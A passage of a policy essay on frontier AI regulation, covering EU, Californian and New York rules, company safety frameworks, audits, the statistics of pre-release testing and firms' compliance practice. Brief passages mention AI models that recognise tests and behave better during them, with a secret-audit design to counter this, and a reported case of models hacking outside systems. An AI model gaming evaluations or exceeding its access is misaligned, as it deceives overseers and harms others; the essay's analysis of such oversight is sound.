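The code is weaker on activity inside the company before release. It covers development and internal use in principle, but it requires the full assessment only before a model goes on the market. Until then, the developer can rely on lighter tests at points it chooses. Its engineers could spend months using a powerful model to build the next one, and the AI Office might learn of this only from the model report.

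### Enforcement by the AI Office

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has also been able to demand documents and order corrections. On 11 September, a Commission spokesman said the office could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). For a model that runs on the developer's own servers, a recall means switching off access. A recall would do little about a model whose weights people have already downloaded.

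The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, they included extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk. Mätzler's firm, which represents model developers in the EU, reads the requests as a sign that the Office expects developers to have their documents ready. The Office has also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and firms that build on other companies' models.

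Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of OpenAI's July security incident from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). The AI Office had no enforcement powers then. It has them now but may still be short of staff. The chairs who drafted the code's safety chapter wanted 100 people in the AI safety unit, nearly three times as many as Stan reported for the unit that evaluates models.

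### California and New York

In the United States, the most detailed legal duties come from California and New York. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's legislature amended its RAISE Act in 2026 to resemble SB 53, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The main duties in both laws apply to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, ten times the EU threshold.

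| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Publish it and follow it | Publish it and follow it |
| Before a new model's release | Publish a report with a summary of the risk assessments | Similar report |
| Serious safety incident | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Report within 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones |

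Neither law sets a capability threshold or requires a licence. New York's original text would have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amendments removed that ban.

The laws make a company's own promises enforceable. California's attorney general can sue a developer that publishes a framework and then ignores it. The developer may still change the framework, but it must publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days. A precise promise is easier to break than a vague one, so the law could encourage companies to write less specific frameworks.

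The penalties are tiny for frontier AI developers. In September, OpenAI was reportedly seeking funding at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). A company would probably worry more about a public finding that it broke its own safety rules than about a $1 million fine.

California's law also regulates more of what happens inside a company than the EU code does. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set, large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The law protects employees who report serious dangers, too.

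The federal government has tried to limit state AI laws. Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* describes an executive order from December 2025 and a Justice Department task force set up to challenge these laws. The White House has also proposed a national framework that would override them, but it had not become law as of July 2026, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026). An executive order can't repeal a state law, so developers must comply with state laws unless a court or Congress intervenes.

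### How a release decision works

All these rules leave the developer to decide how much capability is too much. The companies revise their safety frameworks often. The table uses the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, and the May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which predates its major revision in February 2026.

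| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main risks with thresholds | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated AI research | Weapons of mass destruction, automated AI research |
| If a model crosses a threshold | At "High", safeguards before release; at "Critical", also during development | A safety case before general release; for AI research, also before large-scale internal use | A higher AI Safety Level, with stricter security and limits on misuse |
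| Who decides | Chief executive or a delegate, advised by a safety group | Internal governance councils | Chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |

The thresholds describe what a model would let someone do. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" level for biology if it could give a person with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known biological threat. No single test measures that directly. OpenAI starts with automated tests that it can run often, then has experts study the model more closely where needed. Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" below its critical levels, so it should get a warning before a model becomes dangerous.

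In one test of Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025, people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who had only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had the model scored 63%, according to the system card, the safety report Anthropic published with the model. The groups were small, and writing a good plan is much easier than producing a working weapon.

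Anthropic could not rule out that the model had crossed its threshold, so it released the model with the stricter safeguards as a precaution. These included tighter security for the model's weights and filters that block dangerous answers as the model produces them. Requiring evidence of safety before relaxing the safeguards is a sensible way to handle an unclear result. But Anthropic already had those safeguards ready, so the case doesn't show what it would have done if caution had meant a long delay.

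The power to stop a release mostly belongs to executives. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the chief executive or a delegate decides, and the board can reverse the decision. Anthropic's policy comes closer to a safety veto because the chief executive and a designated safety officer make the decision jointly.

An advisory group is a weak check if executives can disregard it. Basu cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The EU code offers a somewhat better arrangement. A company can meet the code's requirement on responsibilities, for example, by having a senior manager with no role in research or products monitor the risks while a board committee oversees the process.

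In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July, as Lawfare recounts in an October 2026 article on what it calls a "de facto" licensing system. In August the White House discussed a voluntary framework for frontier models with the main developers. The government did not publish the text, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026). That makes it hard for a smaller developer to know what officials would expect of it.

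After release, the companies watch mainly for misuse. They block accounts, look for users who try to get around the safeguards, and fix weaknesses that outside testers find. They also retest a model when it becomes substantially more capable. OpenAI and Google DeepMind plan to revise their safeguards as new evidence comes in.

### Anthropic's pause commitments

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy committed it to pause development if it could not put the required safeguards in place. The revised policy dropped that unilateral commitment. It separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and added regular public risk reports. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that stopping alone would not help anyone while competitors carried on.

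Critics saw this as abandoning a safety promise just as keeping it might start to require sacrifices. On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement's organisers cited the February decision and counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. The signatories also accuse Anthropic of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about.

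Twelve days later, Anthropic announced a delay anyway. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, to January. The delay was meant to improve security and alignment, and Amodei said no incident had prompted it. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on AI capabilities.

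The 14-day wait addresses internal use more directly than the training delay does, because it gives testers time to find problems before the developer uses a model to help build its successor. Two weeks is short for that, and Amodei has suggested that the law should require perhaps 60 to 90 days before a developer uses a much stronger model this way.

The training delay may have little effect, since Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in December that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The delay shows that a developer can slow down without a binding commitment. But Anthropic chose how long it would last and can end it at any time, so outsiders cannot rely on it happening again.

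### Who should set the thresholds

The best argument for letting companies write their own thresholds is that they learn about their models before anyone else and can revise a test within weeks. A legislature that had fixed detailed thresholds in 2023 would probably have chosen poor ones. Companies' published frameworks also gave lawmakers a starting point. The capability tiers in the EU code and California's requirement that developers have a framework both resemble what leading developers were already doing.

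A company that sets its own safety rules decides how strict to be while it stands to lose money from a delay, and it can change a rule when a model is about to break it. OpenAI's framework lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Even with those conditions, the least careful developer could influence how careful the others are.

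Defenders reply that rigid unilateral rules might only hand the lead to a rival developer. This is a serious argument against one company pausing alone for a long time, but a much weaker one against common rules, which would also apply to the rival. Kaplan's reasoning about competitors therefore strengthens the case for regulation, and Amodei has called for legislation that would let the government block risky training.

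Regulators may lack the expertise to write good thresholds, but a developer could propose its own and agree them with an outside body before training, as a medical device maker does with a change plan. The developer could tighten the thresholds freely afterwards, but would need the outside body's approval to loosen them. This would keep most of the company's expertise while preventing it from loosening the thresholds on its own after seeing the results.

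### The White House accord and outside audits

President Trump and six companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which SpaceX now represents.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. A company sets up controls on its models' capabilities and alignment, including some to stop them from hacking other systems. An internal team checks that the controls work, an independent outside auditor assesses them, and a board committee oversees everyone involved. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it morally binding. Amodei called it "a start", according to Basu.

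On 3 December, the companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an auditor by 31 December 2026, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. Minimum standards for internal controls must be in place by 31 January 2027, and the companies will "aim" to have a board committee review compliance by the same day.

The order of these steps is a little odd because the auditors will arrive up to a month before the standards they are supposed to check against, and the first board reviews may happen before anyone has seen how the controls perform. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, also points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract with them.

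Brundage and colleagues propose grading audits by AI Assurance Level (AAL), which offers a way to judge the value of such a contract. The higher the level, the less the auditor has to take on trust. They recommend AAL-1 as the starting point for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as the next step for the leading developers.

The accord does not mention such levels, so two companies could both hire an auditor and get very different scrutiny. For a serious audit, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have access to the model's internals, training processes, records of how the company uses its computing power, governance records and staff interviews, with more access at higher levels. To protect secrets, a few auditors could read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement.

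They would also have auditors examine the company's internal use of AI, its information security and how it makes safety decisions. A test of the released model can't reveal that executives ignored a warning, or that engineers are using a more dangerous model internally. Auditors should be able to choose their own measures instead of only checking the company's, and boards should receive the full reports even if the public sees a shortened version.

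An auditor's independence is harder to secure when the company being audited pays for the audit. The EU code defines an independent evaluator as one with no financial dependence on the developer. It doesn't specify whether an ordinary audit fee counts as dependence, but a small audit firm that gets most of its income from one AI company would be hard to call independent. Brundage and colleagues propose standard contract terms so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor. They also want a non-profit body, modelled on the one that oversees the accountants of US public companies, to supervise the auditors and have the power to revoke their accreditation.

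Such a body would take time to set up, but the accord's auditors are due within weeks. Each company could at least publish who its auditor is, what access the contract gives and who may terminate the contract. Outsiders could then judge whether the auditor could find anything the company would prefer to hide.

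## What testing before release can prove in theory

An auditor with full access to a company still has to work out how much its test results prove. The hypothetical gas firm committed to detecting 99.5% of dangerous pressure rises, with at most one false valve closure a year per hundred stations. Even if its model makes no mistakes in the release tests, what the firm can claim depends on how many tests it ran, and for rare failures it can often claim less than it hoped.

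### The rule of three

Assume that the model fails each trial with the same unknown probability, p, and that the trials are independent, so one result gives no information about the next. The chance of passing one trial is 1 − p, and the chance of passing n in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually take as the upper bound the value of p at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

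(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. After 30,000 trials with no failures, the firm can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 10,000. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

Doctors use the same rule. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons reporting series of operations with no deaths. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes its use for side effects that never appeared in a drug's trials.

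| Claim | Failure-free testing needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| Misses at most 1 dangerous pressure rise in 200 | 600 dangerous pressure rises |
| At most 1 false closure a year per 100 stations | 300 stations for a year |
| Fails less than once in 10,000 trials | 30,000 trials |
| Fails less than once in a billion hours | 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years for one copy |

With twenty dangerous pressure rises a year, the gas firm would need thirty years to collect 600 real ones, so it has to simulate most of them.

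A test that allows no failures can also fail good models. A model that misses one rise in 1,000 is five times better than the firm promised, yet it would fail the 600-trial test 45% of the time. If the firm decides beforehand to allow one miss, it needs about 950 trials to support the same claim, but this model would then pass about 75% of the time.

The upper bound is not an estimate of the failure rate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using such bounds to be conservative can lead to worse decisions later, and recommends openly using all the available information. For example, a new sensor with no failures in 100 trials has an upper bound of 3%. A firm that treated this as the expected failure rate would keep an old sensor known to fail 2% of the time, even if its engineers had good reason to think the new one was better.

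### How drift, attackers and updates break the rule

The rule of three requires trials that resemble real use. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another. They knew of no way to predict the failure rate in one environment from the rate measured in another. The trials must also be independent. If the gas firm makes 600 simulated pressure rises by slightly varying one recorded event, it learns little more than it would from a single trial.

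Drift changes the mix of conditions after the test. Suppose only 300 of the firm's 30,000 failure-free trials came from rural stations. The upper bound on the failure rate for those stations is 1%, a hundred times the overall bound. If rural stations later make up half of those using the software, the overall failure rate could be as high as 0.5% and still be consistent with the original test results.

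Attackers search for inputs that fool a model. If one pattern of sensor readings in a billion does so, random testing will almost certainly miss it, but an attacker who finds it can use it every time. The risk then depends on how hard the pattern is to find, which random testing doesn't measure. Similarly, if a model can recognise a test and behave better during it, the results show only how it behaves under test.

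Each update restarts the count of failure-free operation, because a fix can introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini see no way to regain confidence except to run the software for a long time without a failure caused by the fix. If the gas firm updated its model every week across a hundred stations, it would collect about two station-years of experience with each version, but it needs 300 to support its claim about false closures.

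### The billion-hour problem

Civil aviation commonly limits catastrophic failures to one in a billion hours. This is less extreme than it sounds, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for thirty years would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, according to a calculation that Littlewood and Strigini cite. The chance is higher when counted across all of an aircraft's critical systems.

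*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testers running 10,000 copies continuously would still wait 114 years on average for the first failure.

Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion by asking what an observer with no prior knowledge should believe after a failure-free run. Under their assumptions, the software has an even chance of running for the same time again without failing. After 1,000 hours without a failure, it has only a 10% chance of running another 9,000 without one. To believe after 1,000 hours of testing that the software will run for a million, an observer must have more or less believed it beforehand.

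Finding and fixing bugs doesn't avoid the problem, because testers find frequent faults first. In a command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, the average time between failures rose less than fourfold between the 40th and 130th failures, while total testing time rose almost twelvefold. In some other large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

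Software that acts rarely and that engineers can test quickly is an exception. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a program receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls from over a million years to 1.3 years. Some AI systems that make occasional decisions might qualify, but someone has to know the right answer to every test case. A widely used AI service can also collect millions of trials a day once it is on the market, which is useful for monitoring but comes too late to justify the release.

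### Redundancy, limits on use and arguments from design

Combining several imperfect programs can make a system more reliable. If three programs vote, and each fails independently on one input in a million, at least two will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But Butler and Finelli argue that no feasible test can establish this independence. They describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence would predict.

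Two AI models trained on similar data will probably share many errors, partly because some inputs are hard for any model. A second model is therefore a poor substitute for a mechanical valve that works on a different principle.

A more promising reply is to design the wider system so that it doesn't need near-perfect software. Littlewood and Strigini cite draft guidelines for the British nuclear industry that barred any safety case from assuming that critical software failed less than once in 10,000 demands, so other protection had to provide any further reliability needed. A test of 30,000 demands without a failure can support a claim of that size, which makes testing feasible, though expensive. This approach doesn't suit AI built to do something that no simpler device can do, such as reading an X-ray.

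Engineers also cite good design and past success as evidence that a product is reliable. Littlewood and Strigini model a development method that has produced a sufficiently reliable product n times out of n. If nothing else is known about the method's success rate, the chance that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, there is still a one in twelve chance that the next product will fall short, even assuming that it resembles the others. Mathematical proofs can provide stronger evidence, but they apply to a formal description of the software and its surroundings, which may omit the condition that causes an accident, such as a frozen pipe.

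Because computing costs less than it did in 1993, engineers can now simulate far more tests. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, acknowledge this but say that it makes doubts about the simulator, and about how it judges the results, more important. The gas firm could simulate a million pressure rises overnight, but the results would apply to its real equipment only as far as the simulator was accurate.

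Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) argue in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* that safety claims should include a formal treatment of confidence. Even a small doubt can greatly raise the estimated chance of failure. Suppose an expert is 99% sure that a model fails at most once in 10,000 demands. In the worst case, the model always fails if the expert is wrong, so the chance of failure on the next demand could be just over one in 100. More simulated tests won't reduce that figure if the doubt is about the simulator.

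Some engineers conclude that they should stop quantifying software reliability. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that quantification is possible in at least one meaningful case, and that firms which merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508, the industrial standard that uses SILs, highly recommends statistical testing at its strictest level but notes that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

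Ashmore's position seems right for AI. A firm should calculate what its tests support even when the result falls short of the target, because the gap shows how much other protection the system needs.

### When an updated system is still the same system

Test results are evidence about the version tested, but the AI Act treats an updated system as the same product unless the update is a substantial modification. A model retrained under an approved plan can keep its conformity assessment even if all its weights have changed.

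*High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) compares the Act's approach with a philosophical account of what makes an artefact the same thing over time. On this account, an AI system remains the same only if its function, "trustworthiness profile" and trustworthiness level all stay the same. The profile lists requirements such as accuracy, fairness and robustness, with a way to measure each. The level is an overall grade for how well the system meets them. Ferrario argues that the Act already follows most of this logic but doesn't define the overall grade.

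Ferrario's example is software that sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. During an outbreak that mainly affects older people, the provider retrains it on new data for about a month, adds fairness constraints and changes how it explains its decisions. The hospital's engineers also make changes. Average accuracy stays stable, and the provider insists it is the same system, but many clinicians no longer trust it. The new fairness and explanation features alter the system's profile, so Ferrario's test supports the clinicians unless the first assessment had covered the changes.

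The proposed overall grade is less convincing because Ferrario would allow a temporary decline in one quality if the others remained high. A gas model could then detect fewer dangerous pressure rises but keep its grade by causing fewer false closures, even though people near the pipe would be less safe. The Act sets separate requirements, and a firm should keep a separate minimum for each.

Ferrario also finds that the Act has no test for whether two systems in use at the same time count as the same. The provider of the emergency software has sold it to twelve institutions. If one of them has a serious incident, an authority must decide whether the other eleven need the same correction, even though some may use the software with different settings or under a different brand name. Under Ferrario's test, two systems are the same only if they have the same purpose, profile and current level.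 Identical software could therefore count as two systems if it performed worse at rural stations than in the city. This would at least stop a firm from using results from the city as evidence that the software works at rural stations.

Comparing the old and new versions directly can help a firm judge how much old evidence it can reuse. The firm could run both versions on the same 30,000 representative inputs. If their outputs never differ, the rule of three puts the rate of disagreement below one in 10,000, so the new version's failure rate can exceed the old one's by at most that amount. The firm doesn't need to know the right answers to make this comparison. Retraining will usually change some outputs, and experts can then concentrate on those cases.

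### Update opacity

A planned update can improve a system on average and still surprise its users. The philosopher Joshua Hatherley uses the term "update opacity" for cases where expert users can't explain why the current version and an earlier one give different outputs for the same input.

*Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) gives the example of a hypothetical system that advises doctors whether to treat a stroke patient on site, transfer the patient or wait. After eight months, the hospitals using it upgrade their scanners' firmware, and the provider retrains the model to compensate. Overall performance improves slightly and the system stays within its approved limits, but it now recommends transfer more often for some elderly patients with moderate stroke scores. Doctors who learned when to trust the old version don't know that their habits are out of date.

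In their scenario, four days after the update, a doctor wrongly keeps a patient under observation. The provider can show that the system complied, and the hospital can show that it trained its staff when the system arrived, but neither can show that the doctor knew about the change.

Telling users about every update would make the important ones easy to miss. Ferrario and Hatherley instead propose that the provider measure the system's main qualities at release and after each update, and combine the differences into one distance. If the distance exceeded a threshold, the provider would have to tell users. In the stroke example, a banner would warn that recommendations for patients over 75 may differ. Users could tap it for details, and auditors would have a fuller record.

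The rule works only if the provider measures the right things. In the stroke example, average performance barely changes, so a distance calculated from averages would trigger no warning. The provider would need to track recommendations by age group. It also needs a suitable baseline. If it compares each new version with the original release, then once the system has moved far enough from that release, even a trivial update triggers another warning. If it compares each version with the previous one, small changes can add up without triggering a warning. Comparing each version with the last one that users were told about would avoid both problems.

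### A safety claim with an expiry date

The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) argued that a useful claim of dependability must be explicit, because no system is dependable under all conditions. A 2026 proposal, deVadoss's *Conformance as a Distribution*, applies that idea to AI regulation. A claim about a system's failure rate, valid for a stated use and a limited time, would replace a lasting statement that the system complies.

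Suppose the gas firm also sells software that sorts maintenance requests by urgency. The main parts of its claim might look like this.

| Part | Meaning | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration | The exact model, prompts, tools and settings | Version 3.1 |
| Declared mix | The share of each type of task in real use | 90% routine repairs, 10% possible leaks |
| Failure threshold | The level that the failure rate must stay below | 5% |
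| Certification level | The highest acceptable chance of approving a system that doesn't meet the threshold | 2.5% |
| Monitoring level | How strong the evidence must be before monitoring raises an alarm | 5% chance of a false alarm |
| Horizon | When the claim expires | After 20,000 requests |
| Fallback | What takes over after an alarm, a change or expiry | A human dispatcher |

An auditor tests 400 requests in the declared proportions. If the true failure rate were 5%, the auditor would expect 20 failures and would have less than a 2.5% chance of seeing 11 or fewer. The software therefore passes if it fails at most 11 requests. Software with a true failure rate of 2% would pass about 89% of the time.

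The claim applies only to the configuration tested, so the firm needs a new test for each update. Every test is another chance for a bad version to pass by luck. The "error budget" is the total amount of such error that the regulator will accept, and there are several ways to divide it among tests. In a simulation by deVadoss, a firm seeks approval 24 times, and 30% of its versions have a failure rate exactly at the threshold, which is just too high to qualify.

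| How the firm spends the budget | At least one wrong approval | Acceptable versions approved |
|---|---|---|
| A 5% allowance for every test | 23% of simulations | 94% |
| Half the previous allowance each time | 1% | 21% |
| An allowance that grows after each approval and shrinks after each refusal | 34% | 92% |

The second method controls errors well but eventually blocks almost every update. Unlike the first, the third has a mathematical limit on the proportion of approvals that are wrong. But in this simulation the first method did better than the third on both measures in the table and also had a lower proportion of wrong approvals. That limit would matter more for a firm that submitted mostly bad versions.

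The same proposal criticises the AI Act for setting neither a confidence level nor an expiry date. The criticism about expiry is only partly right, since certificates from notified bodies expire after four or five years. But most Annex III providers assess themselves and receive no such certificate. An expiry date would be an improvement for them, because they would have to reassess their systems even if the software had not changed. Ending the claim after any change goes too far, since it could discourage urgent security fixes.

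A firm may also describe its use too favourably or sell a model that behaves better when it detects a test. The proposal would penalise firms whose declared mix of uses differs from their real traffic. To deal with models that detect tests, an auditor would secretly select a random sample of real cases in advance and judge the results afterwards. In one calculation, a system with a true failure rate of 6% detects every ordinary test and fails 60% less often during those tests. It passes the 5% threshold 74% of the time in an ordinary audit and 0.2% of the time in the secret one. But the secret audit uses live cases, so people may already have been harmed by the time it finds a problem.

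### Who sets the budget, and what it can cover

Under deVadoss's plan, the regulator sets a firm-wide limit on wrong approvals and the firm divides it among its products. The plan doesn't say who decides how often a system may fail, which is the more important decision. Statistics can't determine that number, and Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 2011 that deploying a system under less strict requirements is a social and political decision about acceptable risk. The provider shouldn't make that decision alone because it has a conflict of interest.

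Someone also has to define a failure. The proposal's basic model gives every failure the same weight, so sending a plumber to a dripping tap too early counts as much as ignoring a gas leak. The proposal describes weighting failures by severity as a straightforward extension. The mathematics is straightforward, but choosing the weights means deciding how many early plumber visits are as bad as one ignored gas leak. Separate thresholds for the worst failures would be easier to defend. Assessors must also judge answers accurately. If an assessor wrongly marks 1% of correct answers as failures, even perfect software will appear to exceed a 0.5% limit.

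If a firm switches off its AI after every alarm, AI incidents will fall, but the human dispatchers who take over may be slower or overloaded. The proposal would therefore have regulators count any harm from this fallback when they judge whether safety has improved.

Rights violations are the hardest case, because a 5% failure threshold for hiring software could look like permission to discriminate against one applicant in twenty. An average failure rate can also hide whom the system fails most often. In another of the proposal's examples, a system fails 15% of the time for a group that makes up 1% of users and 2% of the time for everyone else. An audit of 400 random cases would pass it 85% of the time. A reliable test needs 312 cases from that group, so an auditor would need about 31,200 cases if choosing at random, but far fewer if deliberately selecting people from the group.

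Discrimination often becomes visible only when someone compares outcomes across groups, so refusing to measure rates would not protect the people a system unlawfully rejects. No finite test can prove that a system will never discriminate. The sensible compromise is to use a threshold to decide when a firm must stop using a system. Staying below that threshold should not count in the firm's favor when a person brings a complaint, because each unlawful rejection is still unlawful, however few there are.

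Theory can't show how often these problems arise in practice. All the numerical results in *Conformance as a Distribution* come from calculations and simulations, and Ferrario and Hatherley's stroke case is hypothetical. Conventional software has a much longer record, but Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody was collecting even basic evidence on it, such as how often a property that engineers had "proved" turned out to be false.

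## Surveys and trials inside firms

Statistical methods are of little use to a firm that can't say which data trained the model it tested. A few researchers have asked people inside firms how they handle such questions, and others have tried out parts of the AI Act. These studies are small, most with 8 to 15 participants, and they measured effort and opinion but not whether any product became safer.

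*From Obligation to Specification* (Lai, Giesselbach and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of people who turn legal duties into engineering requirements. *Detective Work We Shouldn't Have to Do* (Wang and Groth, 2026) reports interviews about data quality under EU rules, and *Trust and Transparency in AI* (McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews about accountability and compliance more generally. *Operationalizing the EU AI Act in Agile Software Development* (Schrader, Schön and colleagues, 2026) presents a guideline for software teams and practitioners' ratings of it.

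| Study | Participants | Recruitment | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lai and colleagues | 15 survey respondents, nine of them in research or consulting; ten interviewed experts, half of them academics | Researchers' networks, mailing lists, social media | Attracted people already interested in the Act and in AI tools for compliance |
| Wang and Groth | Ten data specialists and four compliance staff in the EU | Researchers' networks, AI events | Mostly large companies; no access to internal systems to check the answers |
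| McCormack and colleagues | 15 professionals in Ireland and the UK | Researchers' networks | No machine-learning engineers |
| Schrader and colleagues | 11 practitioners, from car making to insurance | Networks of two authors, an online forum | Nobody used the guideline; one researcher coded all the interviews |

People who volunteer to discuss compliance probably work for firms that take it more seriously than most. The gaps they describe may well be wider at other firms.

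### How far firms have got

The survey by Lai and colleagues closed on 11 March 2026, when the Act's high-risk duties were still due to start that August. Fourteen of the 15 respondents considered the Act at least rather important for their organisation. Only one said their organisation had fully implemented its internal requirements and was monitoring them. Six were experimenting or adapting their processes, and four were tracking developments.

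Lai and colleagues describe compliance as largely manual. Six respondents relied on checklists, tables or wikis, and six used AI tools under written policies with audit trails. Nobody yet had software that collected evidence automatically or ran compliance checks whenever an engineer changed the code.

Seven respondents (47%) spent less than ten hours a month matching legal duties to their projects and checking the results. Some respondents expected this time to rise by between 20% and about 50% once the Act fully applied. That may be enough for the many respondents who don't work on high-risk systems, but it looks far too low for providers of those systems. Even after a 50% rise, they would have less than 15 hours a month, or about two working days, to maintain the risk file, the technical documentation and the monitoring plan.

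The five respondents who worked in high-risk settings scored 40 out of 100 on the researchers' readiness index, compared with 60 for the others. With so few people, this difference could be chance. It could also mean that people who know the duties well are more aware of what is missing.

### Responsibility that falls between teams

A data analyst at a transport company told Wang and Groth about procedures that the data team expected the legal team to review, while the legal team thought the data team was controlling those procedures. Ten of the 15 people whom McCormack and colleagues interviewed wanted clearer lines of responsibility, and ten described departments that worked in isolation. These counts include only people who raised the subject, so the other five in each case may have agreed.

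Legal and technical staff both told Wang and Groth that they wanted to work together earlier. When lawyers first see a system shortly before release, engineers have little time to change the data or the design. Engineers can also rely on an approval for too long. One compliance specialist said that once the legal team had approved an initial design, engineers felt free to do what they wanted until the next major review. A model could change many times before that review, and any of those changes might be a substantial modification.

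Participants in the study by Schrader and colleagues opposed leaving AI compliance to a single product owner or compliance officer. Their objection was reasonable because developers know where most of the evidence is. But when a whole team shares responsibility, it may be that no one takes it, as happened at the transport company. A firm can divide the work among the team and still name one person with the authority to stop a release.

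### Reconstructing the evidence afterwards

Data usually pass through several teams before they reach a model. A data scientist at a bank joked that tracing one data set from source to model would mean chasing five teams and seven tools. The data scientist also spent weeks each year writing a 200-page compliance report that explained the technical work in plain language. A freelance data engineer said the team could show what it had tested last month but not what had happened at every step.

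Wang and Groth's interviewees said that common tools for tracking models record what changed but not why. Suppose a bank adds one column of customer data from a new source. The bank may have a different legal basis for using those data than for its other data, or have to delete them sooner, but the new version number shows only that the model has changed. Deleting a person's record is also difficult, because traces can remain in old training sets and in values calculated from the record.

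Time pressure makes this worse. Several interviewees said they would block a promising data set of unclear origin until someone had established where it came from. One engineer said they might first run experiments to see whether it helped. That is risky because a team will find it harder to give up the data after seeing its model improve. A simple rule would be to require a documented source before using any data set in an experiment.

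The best remedy is to make records as part of the work. Each time the gas firm trains a model, its software could save the data version, code, settings and test results in one entry. The engineer would add the reason for the change, and the release system would reject any version with an incomplete entry. Two of Wang and Groth's interviewees found in 2025 that AI assistants could summarise code but could not keep the documentation up to date. Newer assistants may be better at this, but they can't recover reasons that nobody recorded.

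Many of the people Lai and colleagues surveyed hoped that AI would take over more of the work, and 11 of the 15 planned to adopt AI tools for engineering requirements within a year. Most would accept an error rate of no more than 10%, and the most popular arrangement was an assistant whose output a person must approve. A 10% error rate is still high, since it would mean about nine mistakes on a checklist of 94 legal requirements. A missed duty is also harder to spot than a badly worded one.

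### Three duties in one start-up

In *Engaged AI Governance*, Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos (2026) followed the work at a start-up that makes training and support software for industry. The firm had about ten people in development and was already certified to ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard. None of its products was high-risk, but its managers wanted to prepare in case future ones were.

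Jarvers, who was also the firm's AI governance officer, condensed the relevant parts of the Act into 14 requirements. In November 2025 eight members of the development team spent 90 minutes comparing these with their current practice, proposing actions and ranking them by impact and effort. The researchers then followed three of the actions over eight weeks.

| Action | Time | Result | Remaining gap |
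|---|---|---|---|
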